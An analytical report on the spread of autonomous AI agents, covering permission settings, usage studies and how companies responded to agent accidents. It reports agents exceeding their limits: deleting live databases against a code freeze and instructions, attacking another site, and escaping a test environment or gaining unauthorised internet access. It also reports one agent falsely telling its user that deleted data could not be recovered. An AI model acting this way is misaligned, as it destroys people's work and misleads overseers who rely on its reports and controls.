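In July 2026, OpenAI limited the cloud browser to public websites. By late November, it also worked on sites where the user had signed in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* shows that the older product, since withdrawn, could already work in signed-in accounts, so the cloud browser was catching up rather than gaining a wider mandate. Users still enter their own passwords, but a sign-in lasts for later tasks until it expires, so the agent stops less often once they have connected their accounts.

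Website owners also limit what these agents can do, whatever the user allows. OpenAI notes that sites decide whether to admit its cloud browser, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. Programmers who give an agent access to their own code rarely need anyone else's permission.

### What people do with Comet

The largest study of a browser agent comes from Perplexity, which employs five of the study's six authors. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of queries from millions of people who used Comet on a desktop computer between 9 July and 22 October 2025. The study counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email program, so a web search alone didn't count.

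They had a model classify every agentic query from a random sample of 100,000 agent users. The model chose the expected topic for 89% of 1,000 test queries. Productivity tasks such as editing documents and managing accounts made up 36% of queries, followed by learning and research (21%), media (16%) and shopping (10%). Personal use accounted for 55% of queries, work for 30% and education for 16%.

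Much of this carries little risk. The five most common tasks, which together made up about 35% of queries, were help with course exercises, summarising research, creating or editing documents, searching for products and searching for research. None normally requires the agent to spend money or write to anyone. Comet could also send emails and make purchases, but people mostly asked it for things they could check before acting.

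Digital technology workers made up 28% of those who tried the agent, and software engineers alone made up 14%. Comet's users were much more varied than Claude Code's, but still far from typical office workers. Yang and colleagues also left out business accounts, people who had opted out of having their data used for training, and the rare queries that triggered more than one agent action. Those queries may include some of the broadest requests.

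An average user who got access to Comet on 9 July made nine times as many agentic queries as an average user who got it on 2 October, when it opened to everyone. The July users had 15 weeks to make those queries and the October users had three, so the difference doesn't by itself show that people use browser agents far more as they gain experience.

The study gives enough figures to compare everyone over the same three weeks. People who got access before October were 32.6% of users, and those who got it in October were 67.4%. The October group made 32.7% of all agentic queries. Since about half of all agentic queries came after 2 October, the earlier users must have made the remaining 17.3% in that period. Dividing each group's share of queries by its share of users gives

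earlier users: 17.3 / 32.6 ≈ 0.53

October users: 32.7 / 67.4 ≈ 0.49

So the two groups used the agent about equally in those weeks. Some of the earlier users had probably stopped by then, so those who stayed may have been somewhat heavier users. Even so, the ninefold difference comes mostly from the earlier users' extra time with the agent, and it isn't evidence that people delegate much more to a browser agent as they get used to it.

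Among people who kept using the agent, the share of travel and media queries fell over time, while the share of productivity, learning and career tasks grew. These people may have come to trust the agent with more important work, or may just have tried the entertaining uses first.

The study can't show how users responded to permission prompts, because it ended before Perplexity let them choose between allowing the agent once and letting it act automatically. Yang and colleagues stopped at 22 October because a major update began the next day.

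### Missing data on permission choices

Perplexity, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published how many users of their browser agents skip confirmations, how often users refuse when asked to confirm an action, or whether either changes with experience. They also don't seem to have published how many people keep using these agents after the first few weeks. We therefore can't say whether auto-approval rises with experience among browser users, as it does in Claude Code.

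The available figures don't show which approval prompts people switch off. *How to Use Claude's Chrome Extension and Browser Agent*, a guide on a software vendor's website, gives nine million installations of Claude's extension, but an installed extension may never have been used. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of two Perplexity products, which found that the more autonomous one did much more work for its users and widened the range of tasks they attempted. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers have built for agents, found little evidence on which environments agents work in and noted that most usage studies cover American platforms.

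A company could usefully publish the share of experienced users who choose automatic action on shopping sites and the share who choose it on reference sites. If people choose different settings for the two, they are judging the stakes, but if they use one setting everywhere, convenience probably matters more.

### How much agent activity lies outside software

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its API in late 2025 and early 2026. Customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and other fields each made up no more than a few percent.

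Counting tool calls exaggerates software's lead, as Anthropic acknowledges, because coding tasks involve long series of edits and test runs. If a coding task took 50 calls and any other task took five, 1,000 calls split evenly between coding and other work would represent 10 coding tasks and 100 others, so software would make up 9% of tasks. The real numbers of calls per task are unknown, but agents may have spread further beyond software than the figure suggests.

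Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. Anthropic's example is emailing a customer. Even if all the irreversible actions came from work outside software, they would make up less than 2% of the calls there. But if an agent reads 150 messages and then sends one reply in each task, less than 1% of its actions are irreversible, even though every task includes one. The share of tasks with at least one irreversible action would be a better measure of risk, but it can't be calculated from Anthropic's sample of single calls.

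Some of the most independent agents in Anthropic's sample did office work or handled money. On Anthropic's ten-point autonomy scale, agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 and agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7, well above the 4.8 for agents that deployed bug fixes to live websites. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Agents that looked up patients' medical records scored only 3.2, so autonomy outside coding seems to vary more by task than by field. Pan and colleagues found that many companies fix their agents' steps in advance, in a sample that included insurance claims, customer care and human resources.

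### Office workers who use coding agents

People increasingly use coding agents for other office work. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers outside software made up about 20% of Codex's weekly users by June 2026, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers rose 137-fold on personal accounts and 189-fold on organisational accounts.

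These multiples start from very small numbers, since OpenAI had designed Codex for programmers. The method may also inflate them. Johnston and colleagues grouped users by what they did with Codex in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. Someone who tried it in August 2025 and soon gave up would have no activity in those 30 days, so they presumably weren't assigned to a group. Leaving such people out would understate the starting number and overstate the growth, especially for non-developers if they gave up more often.

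An office worker who uses Codex isn't necessarily delegating office work. OpenAI reports that engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of what its business staff did with Codex. Some of these staff weren't delegating much. Across all users, only 60% of Codex turns involved an external tool, so many of the rest may have been ordinary conversation.

When knowledge workers do delegate, they mostly ask for reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. These are harder to test than code, but a person can read and correct them before anyone else sees them. The growth in office use therefore shows that more people delegate drafting and analysis, the part of office work most like coding. It is weak evidence of whether they let agents send the results.

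OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* has made that step easier, though, by letting Codex act on sites where the user is signed in, including Gmail, LinkedIn and the customer management system Salesforce. The same agent can now write a sales proposal and send it, so the user's permission settings determine whether a person reads it first.

### Exceptions for messages and live systems

Some heavy users of automated review treat these two steps differently. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, uses automated review in every session but has set it not to approve emails or Slack messages. He told Vorwerck that when writing to another person, "I personally don't like Claude to just act on my behalf."

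Kai Zhou at Nuro makes a similar distinction. He once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning, yet he checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code by hand. Both are text he could correct later, but his team can inspect a pull request before it changes anything, while a review has its effect when the colleague reads it.

Chad Kunsman at Gusto goes back to checking an agent's actions by hand on live systems because of the damage a mistake could do. He weighs the time saved against how likely a mistake is and "how catastrophic that would be". Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted a similar manual check before an agent changes sensitive code.

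These featured customers mostly describe personal habits rather than company rules, but they show that someone can hand over nearly all their coding while keeping control of a few actions that affect other people. Magnussen had to set up his exception for messages himself, whereas Google builds confirmation before a message into its product.

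## Do accidents make users and companies narrow mandates?

Some heavy users keep a few actions for themselves because a mistake could do too much harm. If people generally set mandates by weighing possible harm, they should narrow them after a serious accident, at least for a while. A user might bring back permission prompts, and a company might block a type of action or shorten the longest runs. We would expect autonomy to dip and then return to roughly its old level if it is settling, whereas companies that are still widening mandates would fix the immediate cause and continue.

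People who don't react to an accident may have already taken the risk into account. Suppose a user assumes that one session in 100,000 ends with the agent destroying important data. With a million sessions a day, the user would expect ten such accidents a day, so reading about one of them is no reason to change anything. An accident should change behaviour mainly when it reveals a higher risk than people assumed, or a kind of failure they hadn't thought of.

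### Developers who know of incidents

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 147 developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported none.

Heavier use could explain the gap, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents and for how they were recruited, which lowered the odds ratio only from 3.02 to 2.76 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). In the group without concerns, 20 developers often approved without close review and 26 did not. Multiplying those odds by the adjusted ratio gives

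(20 / 26) × 2.76 ≈ 2.12

which corresponds to a share of about 68%, hardly less than the 70% in the raw data. Heavier use, as far as the survey measured it, therefore explains little of the gap.

Even so, the survey can't show that awareness of incidents makes people careless, because respondents answered it only once. Careless approval may come first and lead to an incident. Suppose that 130 of 200 developers often approve without looking and 70 don't. In the first group, 110 become aware of an incident, and 10 of them then become careful. In the second group, 40 become aware of one. In a survey taken afterwards, 100 of the 150 aware developers (67%) would often approve without looking, compared with 20 of the 50 others (40%). These percentages are close to those in the actual survey, even though every developer who changed in this example became more careful.

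The survey also defined incidents broadly, including, for example, an agent writing passwords directly into code. A developer who heard about that might sensibly inspect the code more closely but go on approving commands as before. Developers who tend to tick many boxes in surveys would also report both more incidents and more careless approvals, although the result held when Wu and colleagues left out the 12 people who gave the same answer for all seven types of action.

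The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the others did. Developers who were more worried took some extra privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from their prompts, but were no more likely to use safeguards.

A better test would follow the same people before and after an accident. Anthropic could probably do this, since it has already graded flagged Claude Code sessions for harm, on a scale where deleting rows from a live database counts as 7 out of 10. It could check which permission modes affected users chose in the month before and the month after the accident, then compare those users with others whose flagged sessions turned out to be harmless.

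### Replit's agent and the live database

Companies' responses are easier to trace than users' because companies announce their changes. The first widely reported case involved Replit, whose agent builds and hosts apps for people who often can't program. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. SaaStr said the lost data included 1,206 executive records and a similar number of company profiles.

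The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demonstration that contained real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Replit was using one database for previews, tests and the live app, so a mistake during testing could destroy data that customers relied on.

Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced separate databases for development and live use, better ways to restore old versions, and a mode in which the agent only plans. Replit still keeps the databases separate, and says in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database but can read a copy of it. The user must approve any update that would change the live database.

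Within two months, Replit expanded other parts of the agent's mandate. The 5 September release in which Replit listed the planning mode also let the agent work on almost any existing codebase, rather than only certain templates. Five days later, Masad introduced Agent 3 as "10× more autonomous", according to TestingCatalog. Replit (2025) announced that it could work for up to 200 minutes at a stretch; Marketing AI Institute gives about 20 minutes for the previous version. Replit's *September 19, 2025* (2025) describes a new setting with four levels of autonomy, from carrying out a task list to "completely autonomous planning".

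After the accident, Replit blocked its agent from touching live data and lengthened its longest runs about tenfold. The first change makes the second less risky, because the agent does less damage if it goes wrong in its third hour. Replit was probably working on Agent 3 before July, and the accident evidently didn't persuade it to delay the release.

We don't know whether Replit's users became more cautious after the accident. Marketing AI Institute reports that Replit's annual revenue rose from $2.8 million to $150 million in under a year, but that period includes months before the accident, and revenue doesn't show which autonomy level people choose. The share of users on each of the four levels would be much more informative, especially among people who had lost data.

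### PocketOS and its hosting company

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a test environment. The agent hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the database. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours.

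Crane and Cursor had each written instructions for the agent, and Crane said "Both safeguards failed simultaneously", according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. Lemkin's code freeze was also an instruction. In both cases, the company that held the data then changed what the software allowed, a change that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

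For PocketOS, that company was Railway, which hosted the database. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a program's request deleted it at once. Railway now applies the delay to both kinds of request and also delays the deletion of backups. The agent's credential gave it access to everything in the customer's account, and Railway promised to clarify how much access each kind of credential provides.

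Harm alone hadn't brought about the delay. Less than two weeks earlier, on 13 April, another customer had lost a volume through the same kind of request. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were permanent and had no grace period. Crane's post, by contrast, had 6.8 million views within days. Railway's chief executive told Leib that the improvements were already in development, so publicity may only have sped them up.

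Railway recovered the data, and its changes limit the damage an agent can do but don't reduce what people delegate to it. Abdelwahab writes that the company wants to serve customers "who are letting the agent do most of the work". Crane kept using agents. He asked for destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, but told Leib, "I still will absolutely use it every day for everything we're doing."

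Other customers reacted similarly. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's forum, one person had added an extra backup and others wanted credentials with narrower access. These are a handful of people who cared enough to post, so their reactions can't show what most customers did.

### Data losses later in 2026

Two more cases fall on either side of the August change of default in Claude Code.

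| Case | What the agent destroyed | Could the owner recover it? | Reported change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database of a demonstration app | Yes | Agent barred from changing live databases |
| Cursor at PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database of a software company | Yes | Host delays all deletions by 48 hours |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Live database, mistaken for a test one | Partly | None |
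| Claude Code (alleged), September 2026 | About 48,000 files and a project's history | Not the history | None |

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported the July case and called it a lesson in the consequences of unlimited access rights. Two weeks later, Anthropic made automated review the default. In the September case, an agent rebuilding a test environment also deleted live files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* identifies the agent as Claude Code and says the deletion took 103 seconds.

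Blaming the new default for the September accident would require knowing which permission mode the developer was using. A person approving commands by hand could also have let this one through, since it looked like part of a routine cleanup. Anthropic went ahead with the new default after several public accidents involving its models, and presented automated review as protection against them. By August it had given the reviewing model more information. For example, Anthropic says that before a command that could discard unsaved work, the reviewing model now receives information on whether there is any.

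Some toolmakers did restore human approval. When Prisma's software for managing database changes detects that an agent is issuing one of the most destructive commands, it refuses to run the command until a human explicitly consents. But Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes such accidents as failures of the tools and says people should be able to delegate database work to agents safely. Prisma says it aims to make the catastrophic action impossible, which would presumably let users delegate more.

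### Signs of restraint among users and employers

The best available data on permissions after an accident comes from Claude Code. In June 2026, two months after PocketOS lost its database, the share of users with a handwritten allow rule was still growing by about a percentage point a week. Users therefore did not abandon such rules in general, but adoption may have slowed. Anthropic didn't publish the growth rate for the period before April, so the two can't be compared. The share also doesn't fall when a frightened user starts reading prompts again, because old rules stay in the settings file. PocketOS used Cursor, so some Claude Code users may have thought the accident had little to do with them.

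Wu and colleagues found that 63% of the developers they surveyed required approval or warnings before risky actions, 53% restricted what agents could access, and 50% wanted an additional human review of high-risk changes. Without an earlier survey, we can't tell whether accidents led developers to take these precautions or whether they had always worked that way.

An employer worried about accidents may widen some permissions to keep staff from using riskier ones. Gusto adopted automated review because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action, according to Anthropic. Anyone counting companies that "restricted agents after an accident" would therefore need to record whether each company used bypass mode or manual approval before.

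Bans are easier to recognise, but a ban is evidence of a lasting response only if it is still in place after the next few model releases. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Researchers could survey those organisations to find out how many blocked or restricted agents after being told, and how many of those had lifted the restrictions six months later.

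### The laboratories' pauses

The companies that train the models reacted much more sharply to their own incidents than their customers seem to have. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a long-running model and later restored it with added monitoring. The same month, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the company later paused training twice. The table lists these decisions alongside Anthropic's changes to its defaults.

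| Date in 2026 | Inside the laboratories | For customers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | | Automated review becomes the default in Claude Code on three plans |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a slowdown in training | |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run | |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports a pause in some training environments | |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models | |
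| 1 October | OpenAI resumes both | |
| 22 October | | Anthropic announces the same default for most Claude apps |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the August slowdown to an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason, early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks. OpenAI might therefore have paused even without an accident. Its *Path to Astra*, from September, says the pause in training models for deployment lasted two weeks.

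Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a pause of several weeks in the company's higher-risk training environments. The pause came the same summer that Anthropic gave customers' agents more freedom to act without permission prompts.

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. According to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, this was the second pause in three months. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it lasted 11 days. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, improved its monitoring, and resumed training with internet access blocked.

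The pause was short, but the block on internet access could last. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, and that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

The pause doesn't seem to have caused a lasting drop in how much OpenAI's staff delegate to agents. The median researcher's use of agents was 62% higher in October than in September. But the pause may have caused part of that increase by lowering September's use. If the figures are monthly totals or averages, a researcher who used agents at a constant rate, except for a complete break from 20 September to the end of the month, would show a rise of at least 50% in October. Researchers could presumably still use less capable models during those days, so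 the true effect was probably smaller. Even so, the 62% figure is a poor guide to how fast use was growing before or after the pause.

### Strict rules inside, wider permissions outside

Different risks explain much of why AI companies pause their strongest models while customers' agents get to act with fewer approval prompts. The pauses concerned unreleased models that might attack other people's systems during training and testing, when no user was there to approve each action. Bringing back prompts in Claude Code would not have prevented OpenAI's incidents. A customer's permission setting mostly determines whether an agent, using a model the company has already tested for release, may change that customer's own files and accounts.

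OpenAI also resumed without going back to having people approve each action. Instead, it limited what its models could reach and strengthened monitoring. This is close to how Codex works for customers by default, in a sandbox with no network access.

The conflict is more serious where the risks overlap. A customer's agent can also harm outsiders if it has working credentials and an internet connection, and a model that a laboratory restricts this month may reach customers within a few months. Anthropic's default relies on a reviewing model to stop harmful actions and doesn't require a sandbox. This is a weaker limit than the one OpenAI chose for its own strongest models after September.
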